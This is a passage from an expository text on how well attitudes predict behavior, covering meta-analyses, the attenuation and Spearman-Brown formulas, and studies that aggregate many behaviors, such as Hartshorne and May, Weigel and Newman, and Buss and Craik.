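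In other studies that Schwartz reviewed, attitudes also tended to predict behavior better when they were measured closer to it. Kelley and Mirer (1974), in *The Simple Act of Voting*, found that attitudes correctly predicted the votes of 85% of people in American presidential elections from 1952 to 1964. Among the voters who seemed most likely to change their minds, the error rate rose by four percentage points each time the number of days between the interview and the election doubled. Norman (1975) asked students twice, three weeks apart, about taking part in psychology research. The later answers correlated .47 with their behavior and the earlier ones .37, but the difference was not significant.

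Schwartz's table also shows that the specific item did much better than the general index at three months, but that the two did equally poorly at six months. The advantage of a well-matched question seems to have disappeared with the longer delay, although the groups were too small to establish this firmly.

To explain this, Schwartz suggested that people often have no ready-made attitude toward something like reading to blind pupils, so they work one out from their general values when somebody asks, and again when the letter arrives. If their general values have not changed, they will probably reach a similar answer both times. The specific item, measured at three months, correlated with volunteering at .47 among the third of students whose general attitudes had changed least between the two questionnaires, and at -.03 among the third whose general attitudes had changed most.

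A researcher can fix a mismatch in the named time by rewriting the question, but a long delay requires asking the question later, or at least finding out how settled people's views are. Schwartz asked about moral obligation rather than whether volunteering would be good or pleasant, and he left open whether more typical attitude questions would lose predictive power at the same rate.

### Averages over many studies

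A single study may find a striking result because the researchers chose a striking case. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, gives a better idea of what is typical.

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior*, combined 88 studies of how well attitudes predict later behavior. The average correlation was .38, well above the .15 typical in Wicker's review. Correlations were higher when the attitude and the behavior were equally specific, but they were also higher when people reported their own behavior and when participants were not students.

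The finding about self-reports complicates the comparison between studies. Researchers can word a question about what people did to match the attitude question exactly, but it is harder to get such a close match with a hidden observer's record or a turnstile count. Well-matched studies may therefore rely more on self-reports. If they do, some of their higher correlations could come from people wanting to sound consistent.

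Eight of the 88 studies avoid most of this difficulty because they compared specific and general attitudes as predictors of the same behavior. Armitage and Christian quote Kraus's combined result, which would have a probability of less than one in ten million if specificity made no difference. This shows that there is an effect, but not how large it is. The average correlations, .54 for specific attitudes and .13 for general ones, are a better indication of its size.

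That difference of .41 is similar to those in the individual studies, where the correlation rose by .49 for the pill, .44 for the Sierra Club and .34 for British voters. These are estimates of the gain from replacing a very badly matched question with a very well matched one. A researcher who already asks about using the pill should expect a much smaller gain from adding a date to the question.

Kim and Hunter (1993) combined 138 correlations between attitudes and behavior and grouped them by whether the attitude's relevance to the behavior was low, moderate or high. Relevance in this sense is much the same idea as compatibility. The more relevant the attitude, the stronger the relation. The average correlation was .47, and it rose to .79 after they corrected for measurement error and other shortcomings of the studies. The corrected figure estimates how closely attitudes and behavior would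 be related if researchers could measure both perfectly. A researcher with an ordinary questionnaire can expect a correlation nearer .47.

Even when the measures match, social pressure and difficulty can weaken the correlation between attitudes and behavior. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), a much larger meta-analysis of 797 studies, found an average correlation of .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was lower when people felt more pressure or found the behavior harder. This was true of attitudes toward performing behaviors as well as attitudes toward issues and social groups. For example, a student may want to speak up in a seminar next Tuesday but keep quiet because everyone else does.

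### A stricter test with a weaker result

Kraus's and Kim and Hunter's results support the rule, but neither is a strict test of it. Schulze and Wittmann (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action*, point out that only 8 of Kraus's 88 studies compared levels of matching directly. They also call Kim and Hunter's sorting very crude, because articles usually print only a few sample questions, and it is hard to judge how well a questionnaire matches a behavior without reading the whole questionnaire.

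Schulze and Wittmann had the complete questionnaires and raw data from 27 unpublished studies, all student theses at a German university, with 4,499 participants. They trained three psychology undergraduates to rate how well the measures in each study matched on the four elements, from 1 (no compatibility) to 5 (perfect compatibility). The raters did not know the studies' results, so this test avoids the main objection to the 1977 review. Their ratings of how well attitudes matched intentions agreed closely, with a reliability of .86.

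But only 2 of the 27 studies had recorded behavior, so Schulze and Wittmann left it out and examined the earlier links in Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, such as how well attitudes predict intentions and how well beliefs about an action predict the attitude toward it. If compatibility is as general a principle as its supporters think, it should strengthen those links too.

On every link Schulze and Wittmann could test, relations tended to be stronger in better-matched studies, but some of the differences were close to zero and none was statistically significant. They called the effect "somewhat low and disappointing."

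The effect was largest for attitudes and intentions, where each additional point on the five-point scale went with about eight percentage points more shared variance. If the effect is real, going from the middle of the scale to the top would add 16 percentage points, enough to raise a correlation from about .45 to .60. But 27 studies are too few to measure the effect precisely. Judging by the published margin of error, the true figure for each point on the scale could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18 percentage points.

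### Why the two kinds of evidence differ

One likely reason is that the theses did not differ enough in how well their measures matched. Wittmann had encouraged the students to follow Ajzen and Fishbein's recommendations, so few of them would have tried to predict a specific intention from a very general attitude. More than half the studies got a perfect 5, and none averaged below 4, for the link between the social pressure people felt and their beliefs about what particular people wanted them to do, so Schulze and Wittmann could not test compatibility on that link. The ratings for context or time also did not vary on several parts of the questionnaires, which is another reason so little is known about those two elements.

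The measured gain from matching can depend heavily on which questions are compared. Across all four of Davidson and Jaccard's questions, the correlation rose from .08 to .57. If they had asked only the last two, it would have risen from .53 to .57, and their study would not be cited as dramatic evidence for matching. Both comparisons are valid, but they address different questions about how much matching helps.

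The theses also differed in many other ways. Their subjects included abortion, military service, health food and working with a computer, and the average age of the participants ranged from about 15 to 44. One thesis asked about credit cards and another about paying with credit cards. Only the second named the action, but different people took part in each, and their intentions may have been easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the wording. In Davidson and Jaccard's survey, the same women answered all four questions, so differences between people could not affect the comparison.

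Using intentions in place of behavior also makes the comparison less direct. People reported their attitudes and intentions in the same questionnaire, usually within minutes of each other, so they had no time to change their minds and nothing like a bus strike or a sick child could interfere. A closer match may therefore raise the correlation with intentions by a different amount than it would raise the correlation with behavior.

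Schulze and Wittmann also made a simpler comparison, between the 19 studies that asked about an action, such as moving to East Germany, and the 8 that asked about an object, such as jobs in East Germany. On average, attitudes toward an action shared 38% of their variance with intentions (a correlation of roughly .62), and attitudes toward an object shared 17% (roughly .41).

Schulze and Wittmann concluded that this difference was not significant either, because the margins of error overlapped (32% to 44% for actions and 1% to 33% for objects). This is a common mistake. Two estimates can differ significantly even when their margins overlap slightly, because it is unlikely that one estimate is far too high while the other is far too low. Calculated from those margins, the difference of 21 percentage points is about 2.4 times its standard error, and about 2 times is normally enough for significance.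 The calculation is approximate because one group has only eight studies, but the result supports the principle more than they concluded.

Matching did not clearly strengthen the other links. Beliefs about an action and evaluations of its consequences together explained 41% of the variance in attitudes toward actions. The corresponding figure for attitudes toward objects was 38%, a negligible difference given the wide margins of error. Even among studies that asked about an action, the relation between attitude and intention varied more than chance would explain.

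## Why does adding up many behaviors raise the correlation?

A general attitude, such as how someone feels about the church, predicts the total of many acts better than it predicts any single act. The reasons are mathematical and require only school algebra.

### One act on one day

Imagine that a researcher records several things people in a town do for their church, such as attending on a given Sunday, putting money in the plate or helping at the summer fair. A person's score on any of these acts has two parts. One is a general tendency to support the church, which affects all the acts. The other is everything peculiar to that act and that moment, such as a cold, a lack of cash or a visiting grandmother. In symbols:

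x = T + e

Here x is the score on the act, T is the tendency, and e is the combined effect of the influences peculiar to that act. Suppose x is standardized, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. If T and e are unrelated across people, their variances add up to 1. Say the variance of T is .15 and the variance of e is .85.

A correlation is the average product of two standardized scores. For two different acts, the product is:

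(T + e₁)(T + e₂) = T² + Te₂ + Te₁ + e₁e₂

The influences peculiar to one act are uncorrelated with the tendency and with the influences peculiar to the other act, so the last three terms average zero over many people. The remaining term, T², averages .15, which is the variance of T. The correlation between two acts is therefore the share of each act's variance that comes from the tendency behind both.

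The figure of .15 is also the reliability of a single act, if another act of the same general kind counts as an equivalent form of the measurement. *Standard Formulation*, a set of notes on measurement, explains that the correlation between a measure and the tendency behind it equals the square root of the measure's reliability. The square root of .15 is about .39, so even someone who knew exactly how inclined each person was to support the church could predict a single act with a correlation of only about .39.

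### How noise weakens a correlation

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out what happens when both measures contain noise. Trafimow, Hyman and Kostyk (2023), in *Enhancing Predictive Power by Unamalgamating Multi-item Scales*, use this result, the attenuation formula, to show how reliability limits prediction. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

r = t × √(A × B)

- r is the correlation the researcher observes.
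- t is the correlation the researcher would observe if neither measure contained random error.
- A is the reliability of the attitude measure.
- B is the reliability of the behavior measure.

Suppose an attitude scale has a reliability of .90, a single act has a reliability of .15, and t is .544, a value chosen to give a round result. The square root of .90 × .15 is .367, so r is .20. A perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise r only to .21, whereas a perfectly reliable measure of the tendency in people's behavior would raise it to .52. Researchers who added statements to an attitude scale but still recorded only one act were improving the measure that was already more reliable.

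Studying more people does not help either. The textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* points out that no increase in the number of observations reduces this kind of weakening. A survey of 2,000 townspeople estimates the weakened correlation more precisely than a survey of 200, but does not make it any stronger. Measuring each person more often does help.

Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed .20 by .367 to recover .544. Kim and Hunter's corrected average of .79 includes this kind of correction. But Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that the correction does not change the quality of the measures or their power to predict.

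### How reliability grows with the number of acts

Spearman and another British psychologist, William Brown, independently published a formula in 1910 for how much reliability a longer measure gains. For a total over several acts, it is:

R = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

R is the reliability of the total, k is the number of acts, and p is the average correlation between one act and another.

The formula follows from how the two parts of each act add up. The tendency is the same in every act, so a total over k acts contains it k times. This multiplies its variance by k², making its contribution k²p. The peculiar influences differ from act to act and partly cancel, since a person who misses church because of a cold may have plenty of cash when the collection plate comes round. Their variances add, giving k(1 − p). Dividing the tendency's contribution by the total variance, k²p + k(1 − p), gives the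 formula.

When p is .15, the sum of five acts has 25 × .15 = 3.75 units of variance from the tendency and 5 × .85 = 4.25 from everything else, so its reliability is 3.75/8, or .47. With twenty acts, the two amounts are 60 and 17, and the reliability is .78.

The formula also works when the starting point is a total of several acts. The University of Florida's *Formulae for Reliability Studies* has the same formula with L, the change in length, in place of k. If a five-act total has a reliability of .47, making it four times as long raises the reliability to .78, the same answer as before.

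### The correlation between an attitude and a total

Besides knowing how reliable the total is, a researcher also wants to know how well the attitude predicts it. Let a be a person's standardized attitude score, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be the person's standardized scores on k acts. Let r be the average correlation between the attitude and a single act.

The average product of a and the total is the sum of the average products of a and each act, which is kr. To turn this into a correlation, one divides by the standard deviation of the total, because the total is no longer in standardized units. For two acts, the square of the total is:

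(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

Each squared score averages 1 and the product x₁x₂ averages p, so the variance is 2 + 2p. With k acts there are k squares and k(k − 1) products, and the variance is k + k(k − 1)p. The correlation is therefore kr divided by the square root of that variance, which simplifies to:

correlation with the total = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)p)

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote the same formula from a 1978 paper by Hogarth on how many experts a decision maker should consult. Hogarth's version replaces the acts with the experts' forecasts and the attitude with the outcome being forecast. Hogarth averaged the forecasts rather than adding them, but this doesn't change the correlation.

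Suppose the attitude correlates .20 with a typical act and the acts correlate .15 with each other. For five acts, kr is 5 × .20 = 1 and the variance of the total is 5 + 20 × .15 = 8. Dividing 1 by the square root of 8 gives a correlation of .35 between the attitude and the total. The table shows the results for larger numbers of acts.

| Number of acts | Reliability of the total | Correlation with the attitude | Equivalent number of uncorrelated acts |
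|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | .20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | .47 | .35 | 3.1 |
| 10 | .64 | .41 | 4.3 |
| 20 | .78 | .46 | 5.2 |
| 100 | .95 | .50 | 6.3 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .52 | 6.7 |

Going from one act to five adds .15 to the correlation, while going from twenty to a hundred adds less than .05. The gains shrink because less noise is left to remove. Influences peculiar to individual acts make up 85% of the variance of one act, 22% of a twenty-act total and 5% of a hundred-act total.

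The last column gives another way to see this. Acts that correlate with one another partly repeat the same information, so k of them are equivalent to only k / (1 + (k − 1)p) uncorrelated acts that predict the attitude equally well. Clemen and Winkler derived this expression for experts, and Broomell and Budescu show that it is essentially Hogarth's formula in another form. Experts' judgments tend to correlate with one another much more strongly than acts do. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of its page sales correlated at .60 on average. By this formula, the thirteen were equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasters, while thirteen acts that correlate at .15 are equivalent to between four and five uncorrelated ones.

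As the number of acts grows, the correlation approaches r/√p = .20/.387 = .52. This ceiling is the correlation between the attitude score and the tendency itself, once the accidental influences on single acts have averaged out. It is below 1 partly because the questionnaire is somewhat noisy, but mostly because an attitude differs from a tendency to act. People also support a church out of habit, family duty or loneliness, and these motives affect all their acts, so adding up more acts doesn't remove their influence.

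If the attitude's correlation with each act stays the same, the formula implies that the total correlates less with the attitude when the acts correlate more with each other. For example, suppose the attitude correlates .20 with each of twenty acts. Raising the correlation between the acts from .15 to .30 makes the total more reliable (.90 rather than .78) but lowers its correlation with the attitude from .46 to .35. Trafimow and colleagues stress that this contradicts the usual advice to make the parts of a scale agree as closely as possible. It happens because the acts have more in common, but the attitude accounts for no more of any of them. The extra common part must come from something else, such as living next door to the church, and adding up the acts accumulates that too.

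Adding up behaviors also improves only the prediction of the total. A researcher who knows how someone feels about the church can predict fairly well how much that person will do for it over a year, but the correlation between attitude and attendance this Sunday is still .20. Diener and Larsen (1984) remark in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* that anyone who averages over occasions tacitly admits that single responses are likely to be inconsistent.

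### Twenty Sundays or twenty different acts

So far, the term "peculiar influences" has covered two different things. Some influences are temporary, like a cold. Others are permanent but affect only one kind of act. A woman who works on Sundays will miss church every week, although she may give generously and help at every fair. Whether a total removes such influences depends on what the researcher adds up.

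Suppose that the general tendency supplies .15 of the variance of an act, as before, that lasting influences on that kind of act supply .35, and that momentary ones supply .50. Attendance on one Sunday then correlates with attendance on another at .15 + .35 = .50, because the lasting influences are present both times. Attendance still correlates with giving money at .15. Suppose too that the attitude toward the church is related only to the general tendency. A researcher who can afford twenty observations of each person might spend them in any of these ways:

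| Twenty observations | Influences that average out | Correlation with attitude toward the church |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance on 20 Sundays | Momentary | .28 |
| 5 different acts, 4 times each | Momentary, and most of the lasting ones | .40 |
| 20 different acts, once each | Momentary and lasting | .46 |

A record of attendance over twenty Sundays has a reliability of about .95 as a measure of churchgoing, whereas the total of twenty different acts has a reliability of only .78 as a measure of support for the church. Yet the general attitude predicts the attendance record much less well than it predicts the total. Adding more Sundays would hardly help, because the correlation is already very close to .28, the ceiling for repeating this one act. Corey's five tests were also a record of one repeated act.

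Repeating an observation raises the correlation only if the momentary influences change between observations. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook on hiring tests, applies the formula to a test with a reliability of .50 that correlates .40 with a measure of job performance. Doubling the test's length raises that correlation to .46. Giving the same test twice has the same effect, but only if enough time passes for people to forget their earlier answers. Similarly, two services on one Sunday are poor repetitions, since the same cold can keep someone away from both.

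In practice, the two kinds of total overlap. Diener and Larsen point out that some time always passes between one situation and the next, and that situations always differ somewhat over time. A record of church attendance on twenty Sundays might include Easter, a baptism and a visiting preacher. But it still covers only one action, so it supports conclusions about attendance over time rather than about giving or volunteering.

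The personality psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in a 1980 article that aggregation reduces error and determines how far a finding generalizes to other occasions, situations or behaviors. He concluded that single items of behavior tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad disposition.

### Two ways to reach a match

Adding up different acts is one way to reach compatibility. The other is to ask about attending church and record attendance on enough Sundays to measure it reliably.

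To compare the two approaches using the same invented figures, suppose the attitude toward attending correlates .45 with attendance on one Sunday and reflects a person's settled tendency to attend, whatever that tendency comes from.

| | Attendance on one Sunday | Attendance on very many Sundays | Total of very many different acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the church | .20 | .28 | .52 |
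| Attitude toward attending church | .45 | .64 | .35 |

Each attitude correlates most strongly with the reliable record that matches it. If researchers pair each attitude with the other's record, the correlations fall to .28 and .35, even though both records are now free of momentary noise. Even perfect reliability does not make up for a mismatch, because the settled tendency to attend and the general tendency to support the church correlate at only .55, and each mismatched correlation is the matched one multiplied by .55.

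The specific question correlates at .45 without any aggregation, but adding more behaviors would not make it a good predictor of someone's general support for the church.

Breadth is harder to achieve when measuring behavior. Schulze and Wittmann write that researchers can make a set of questions general in one of the four elements by leaving the element out, covering every conceivable example of it, or choosing typical examples, though it is very hard to decide whether a selection is typical or complete enough. A question about giving money can omit the setting, but an observer can't, because every act of giving happens in a particular place. The observer therefore has to sample, and if the sample consists of acts that were easy to record, the total will measure only those acts.

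### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula for the correlation with a total is exact for acts that a researcher has already recorded, standardized and weighted equally. It only rearranges the correlations in the data, so it does not depend on a theory about tendencies or errors. Researchers make assumptions when they use the formula to predict how adding more acts would change the correlation, or when they treat the total as a measure of something.

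Adding up behaviors raises the correlation only if the behaviors share a tendency. Trafimow and colleagues imagine a "personal profile" that adds up the number of digits in a person's street address, the number of letters in their surname and the number of their birth month. People would give nearly the same answers a month later, so the total would be very stable. But the three numbers are unrelated, and including more facts of this kind would not make the total a measure of anything.

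If one attitude predicts every act, there is also a limit on how weakly the acts can correlate with each other. If the attitude correlates .20 with every act in an unlimited supply, the acts must correlate at .04 or more on average. Otherwise the ceiling, r/√p, would exceed 1, which is impossible. A researcher whose projection exceeds 1 has either estimated the correlations badly from too few people or overestimated the supply of such acts.

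The acts need not be equally good measures of the tendency or reflect only one trait. Ellis (2023), in *Spearman-Brown Formula and Random Test Forms*, shows that under fairly general conditions, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the Spearman-Brown formula gives as items are added, provided the items are a random sample and their errors are independent for any given person. For short tests that mix several traits, though, Ellis found in simulations that estimates of reliability can be too high, so the formula may overstate the benefit of lengthening the test.

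For the correlation to rise, the added behaviors have to be about as closely related to the attitude as the old ones. A longer list doesn't help if people do most of the things on it for other reasons. Trafimow and colleagues consider a scale whose first item correlates .50 with what it should predict, while every further item correlates only .10. If the items correlate with each other at .10, adding one weak item lowers the scale's correlation from .50 to .40, and adding four lowers it to .34.

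The researcher must also score every act in the right direction. If attending church counts as support for it, signing a petition against its new parking lot must be reverse-scored. Suppose each of twenty acts correlates .20 with the attitude when scored correctly. If ten were scored backwards, their correlations would become −.20 and cancel the other ten, and the total would correlate zero with the attitude.

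Finally, the errors must not all be shared. Independent errors tend to cancel, but anything that affects every act in the same direction accumulates just as the tendency does. The web tutorial *Spearman-Brown formula* (2021) classes such shared errors as a problem of validity rather than reliability, meaning that the total consistently measures something other than what the researcher intended. For example, if the priest rates all twenty acts from memory and remembers likable people as more helpful than they were, every score will partly measure likability. Twenty more ratings by the same priest would make the total more reliable but would not remove any of that error. Ratings by several people who know the person in different ways could reduce it.

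## What have studies of pooled behavior found?

The formulas alone can't show how strongly real acts correlate with one another, or how high the correlation with a general attitude or trait rises when the acts are added up. The evidence on both comes from studies of schoolchildren in the 1920s, surveys of religious and dominant behavior, one field experiment on the environment, and diaries.

### Honest and helpful children

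Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, whose work on children's honesty helped start the argument about traits, tested about 11,000 American schoolchildren. Most of their tests gave children a chance to cheat or help when they didn't know anyone was keeping track. In one, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In another, children tried to put dots inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a high score meant the child had peeked. To measure helpfulness, they gave each child a kit of school supplies and invited the child to give some away, or asked the class to collect pictures and stories for children in hospital.

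On average, one test of helpfulness correlated with another at only about .20. At that level, about 56 of every 100 children in the more helpful half on one test will also be in the more helpful half on the other. Correlations like this led Hartshorne and May to their conclusion about specific habits.

But they also asked teachers and classmates about each child's reputation for helpfulness, and the total score over five tests correlated with reputation at .61. They remarked that even ratings of intelligence seldom correlated above .50 with intelligence tests. Half a century later, in *Behavioral Development and Construct Validity*, Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley (1983) used the same data to argue the opposite, that children do differ in general helpfulness but a single test is too noisy to reveal it.

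The difference between .20 and .61 overstates the effect of pooling. The .20 is the correlation between one test and another, while the .61 is the correlation between a total score and a child's reputation, which already sums up months of observation in many situations. If five tests correlate .20 with each other and their total correlates .61 with reputation, a single test must correlate with reputation at about .37. Adding up the tests therefore raised that correlation from .37 to .61. For the tests alone, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that two totals of five tests each would correlate at about .56. In a roughly similar comparison from the honesty data, a set of copying tests correlated .52 with a set of tests of other classroom cheating.

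Diener and Larsen noticed that later research had also pooled behavior implicitly, by using raters, who form an impression over many occasions. Koretzky, Kohn and Jeger (1978) had independent raters judge delinquents in different situations and found moderate consistency, with correlations of .42 for apathetic behavior and .52 for angry or defiant behavior. Dudycha (1936) used single responses to measure punctuality in a variety of settings and found little consistency.

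The two readings of Hartshorne and May's data differ mostly in emphasis. With a correlation of .20, the tests share about a fifth of their variance, and Hartshorne and May stressed the other four fifths. That emphasis suits a teacher who wants to predict whether a child will share pencils on Thursday, because one earlier kindness is a poor guide. The shared fifth matters more if the teacher is choosing a child to look after a new classmate all term.

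However, the common part may not be helpfulness. The tests of helpfulness took place at school, at the request of adults, so a child who was eager to please might have done well on all of them and also earned a good reputation.

### A hundred religious acts

Fishbein and Ajzen designed a study to compare single acts with totals across many acts. In *Attitudes Towards Objects as Predictors of Single and Multiple Behavioral Criteria* (1974), they gave 62 college students five scales measuring attitude toward religion. The students also marked which of 100 religious behaviors, such as praying before meals, they had performed. Fishbein and Ajzen treated each answer as a measure of a single act and also combined the answers into behavioral indices.

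Fishbein and Ajzen's 1977 review reports that the average correlation with a single act in their study was between .12 and .15, depending on the attitude scale, while the average correlation with indices combining many acts was .63. The correlations therefore depended heavily on whether the researchers predicted one act or many, and hardly at all on which of the five scales they used. Rushton and colleagues quote other figures for this study, perhaps because they averaged a different set of its many correlations. Fishbein and Ajzen's summary is the safer guide because they had the data.

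Judging from these figures, the acts correlated with each other at only about .03 to .05. Knowing that a student had done one thing on the list would hardly help predict whether the same student had done another.

Part of the reason is that yes-or-no acts cannot correlate strongly when one is much rarer than the other. Suppose half the students have prayed before a meal and 5% have considered joining a religious order. Even if everyone who has considered joining an order has also prayed before a meal, the correlation is only .23, because most of those who have prayed have never considered joining. A long list with many rare acts will therefore have low correlations between its items, even if some of the students are very religious.

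When acts are this loosely related, it is worth measuring many of them. If the attitude correlates .14 with each act and the acts correlate .04 with each other, the attitude correlates .50 with the total of 25 acts and about .63 with the total of 100.

The main weakness of the study is that it relied entirely on students' reports of their own behavior. Some may have wanted to seem more or less religious than they were. A bias that affects every answer accumulates when the answers are added together. Suppose it accounts for only 1% of the variance in each answer, a correlation of .10. If the answers correlate at .04 with one another, the bias will correlate at .45 with the total over 100 acts and account for 20% of its variance. If the students also shaded their answers on the attitude scales, some of the .63 correlation reflects how they wanted to appear.

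The students were also reporting what they had already done. A student who grew up going to church every week may have a favorable attitude as a result. A high correlation between present attitudes and past acts therefore does not show that attitudes predict future behavior.

### Fourteen chances to help the environment

Weigel and Newman (1976) dealt with both problems in a field experiment, *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure*. They measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a medium-sized town with a previously tested scale. Over the next eight months, they offered each of them the same opportunities to do something for the environment and recorded who took them.

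There were fourteen acts in three groups. Residents could sign three petitions and circulate one, join a litter pick-up and bring a friend, and put out material for recycling in each of eight weeks.

| What the attitude had to predict | Number of acts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A single act (average) | 1 | .29 |
| Litter pick-up | 2 | .36 |
| Recycling | 8 | .39 |
| Petitions | 4 | .50 |
| All three groups together | 14 | .62 |

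The three intermediate indices average .42, about halfway between the single acts and the whole.

Offering everyone the same opportunities is an advantage over a checklist. On a checklist, someone who was never asked to circulate a petition looks the same as someone who refused.

The recycling index contained twice as many observations as the petition index but was predicted less well. This would be expected if the same lasting influences, such as having room in the garage for bottles, mostly determined recycling in all eight weeks. The comparison is not clear evidence of this, though, because signing a petition takes little more than an opinion and may be easier to predict anyway.

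Weigel and Newman's figures imply an average correlation of about .16 among the fourteen acts. Rounding in the published correlations alone could put this anywhere from about .15 to .17, and the formula assumes that the index weights all the standardized acts equally. The same calculation suggests an average correlation of only about .18 among the three groups, so a resident's petition signing was a poor guide to their recycling. The broad index worked because it combined behaviors that had rather little in common apart from their link to the same attitude.

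The sample of 44 people makes all of these estimates imprecise. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .40 to .77 for the full index, and from about zero to .54 for a single act. The average single-act correlation of .29 was not statistically significant at the usual level.

The formula also made some increase almost certain. Weigel and Newman learned from their eight months of fieldwork how large the increase was for real people and petitions.

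### Which acts belong in the total?

Personality psychologists can run the same test with a trait scale in place of the attitude scale. James Jaccard did this for dominance in 1974. According to Buss and Craik (1980), in *The frequency concept of disposition*, personality scales correlated around .20 with single acts of dominance and around .60 with the number of acts, out of 40, that people said they had performed.

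Jaccard's study is a useful comparison with the two studies on attitudes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages. The limit is the ceiling for an index of unlimited length.

| Study | Acts | Source of behavior data | Single act | Index | Implied correlation between acts | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishbein and Ajzen: religion | 100 | Self-report | .12 to .15 | .63 | .03 to .05 | about .7 |
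| Jaccard: dominance | 40 | Self-report | about .20 | about .60 | about .09 | about .7 |
| Weigel and Newman: environment | 14 | Researchers' records | .29 | .62 | about .16 | about .7 |

The indices reached nearly the same correlation, although the correlations for single acts were very different. Fourteen acts were enough in the environmental study because each was more closely related to the attitude, while Fishbein and Ajzen needed many more religious acts because those were so loosely related to it. The agreement on a limit of about .7 may be partly luck, since the studies were few and the two for which the sample size is given above were small. Still, it suggests that general attitudes and traits leave much of the variation in behavior to be explained by habit, family and circumstance, even after the accidents of single acts have averaged out.

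Jaccard's total treated all 40 acts as equally good examples of dominance. Buss and Craik asked whether it matters which acts go into the total. They borrowed an idea from research on how people use categories. Just as a sparrow is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, taking command after an accident may be a better example of dominance than asking someone out on a date.

They began by having 75 students think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people might do. The students' answers, with some additions from existing questionnaires, produced a list of 100 acts. Then 22 experts in personality psychology and 57 other students rated how good an example of dominance each act was. The experts and the students largely agreed. Their top choices included issuing orders that got a group organized, taking charge at a committee meeting and deciding which programs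 everyone would watch on television. Deliberately arriving late for a meeting and hanging up on a lover were among the weaker examples.

In the main study, another 83 students completed the dominance scales from the California Psychological Inventory (CPI) and Jackson's Personality Research Form (PRF), and rated their own dominance on a single seven-point scale. A week later they reported which of the 100 acts they had ever performed. Buss and Craik divided the acts into four indices of 25 each, from the best examples of dominance to the worst.

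| Acts in the index | CPI scale: men / women | PRF scale: men / women | Single self-rating: men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 best examples | .48 / .31 | .67 / .47 | .25 / .31 |
| Next 25 | .32 / .21 | .45 / .31 | .26 / .15 |
| Next 25 | .26 / .31 | .42 / .48 | .04 / .27 |
| 25 worst examples | .14 / .05 | .33 / .26 | .29 / .12 |

The average correlation with a single act, across all 100 acts, was .16 for the CPI scale, .20 for the PRF scale and .10 for the self-rating. Pooling the 25 best examples produced considerably higher correlations. The CPI scale predicted an index of the 25 worst examples no better than it predicted an average single act. Most of those acts must have been almost unrelated to the scale, so pooling them could do little to raise the correlation.

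The raters judged the acts by their meaning, without having seen the correlations, and identified the predictable ones. This matters because a researcher who drops acts after finding that they correlate poorly can make almost any index look good.

The self-rating did not show the same pattern among men and predicted every index rather weakly. One likely reason is that the self-rating was a single question, and pooling the acts does not reduce the noise in the predictor.

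A few single acts correlated strongly with the PRF scale. The highest correlation was .64, close to that of the best index in the table, and the lowest was -.19. Some of that spread is due to chance. If every act had a true correlation of .20, a sample of 83 students would still produce values from about -.07 to .47 among 100 acts. The actual range was wider, so some acts really were better indicators than others. But an act chosen because it had the highest correlation in this sample would probably have a lower one in the next.

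The students' wish to look good is a more serious complication, since both the scales and the acts were self-reports. Most groups of raters considered the more dominant acts more desirable. Across the 100 acts, those rated more desirable also tended to correlate more strongly with the CPI scale (.62). Buss and Craik attribute this to the scale's emphasis on constructive forms of dominance, but it could also mean that students who like to present themselves well claimed both the trait and the acts. The PRF results are more reassuring, because that scale's correlations with the acts were much less related to desirability (.24), and it too predicted the best examples of dominance better than the worst.

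In a 1981 follow-up, *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions*, Buss and Craik assembled lists of 100 acts for other traits. Indices of highly typical acts were again easier to predict than indices of marginal ones, for aloofness and gregariousness as well as dominance.

### Averaging over days

A researcher can also follow the same people for several weeks and average their daily records, instead of collecting different acts. Seymour Epstein did this in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), a set of four studies that psychologists often cite as the main demonstration of aggregation in personality research. His data included self-ratings, ratings by others and behavior that an observer could count.

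Measures from one day usually predicted those from another poorly, with correlations often below .30. Averages over about two weeks often correlated above .80. This is close to what the Spearman-Brown formula predicts: if single days correlate at .25, fourteen-day averages should correlate at .82. Epstein also found that objective behavior was reliably related to personality questionnaires once enough of it was averaged.

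Epstein's averages mainly show that behavior is stable over time. A student who is reliably cheerful in one daily routine might not be cheerful in a different one, and Walter Mischel and Philip Peake later made this their chief objection.

Diener and Larsen collected data that could be used to examine both kinds of agreement. They gave 42 students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. When the alarm sounded, the students rated their feelings at that moment on 41 scales, including how happy, frustrated, sociable or physically active they felt, and noted what they were doing. They handed in their forms every day so that nobody could fill in a week's worth from memory. The students completed 3,512 of a possible 3,528 reports.

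The students' average levels of positive and negative feeling had stabilities of .79 and .81 over three weeks. If each average covered about 42 reports, these figures imply that two single reports by the same students would correlate at less than .10. Averaging someone's mood reports over a few weeks therefore gives a good measure of how happy that person generally is, even though a single report from a random moment is almost worthless for this purpose.

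The averages could have been stable because each student had a consistent habit in using the rating scale. One student may write "4" for mild contentment and another only for real joy, and this difference would affect a six-week average just as a lasting mood would. Diener and Larsen therefore asked the students to describe how they felt when they gave particular answers, and had two raters score the intensity of the descriptions. They also measured the students' tendency to give socially desirable answers. Correcting for both lowered the stability only slightly, to .76 for positive feeling and .77 for negative feeling. Fishbein and Ajzen's totals need a similar check.

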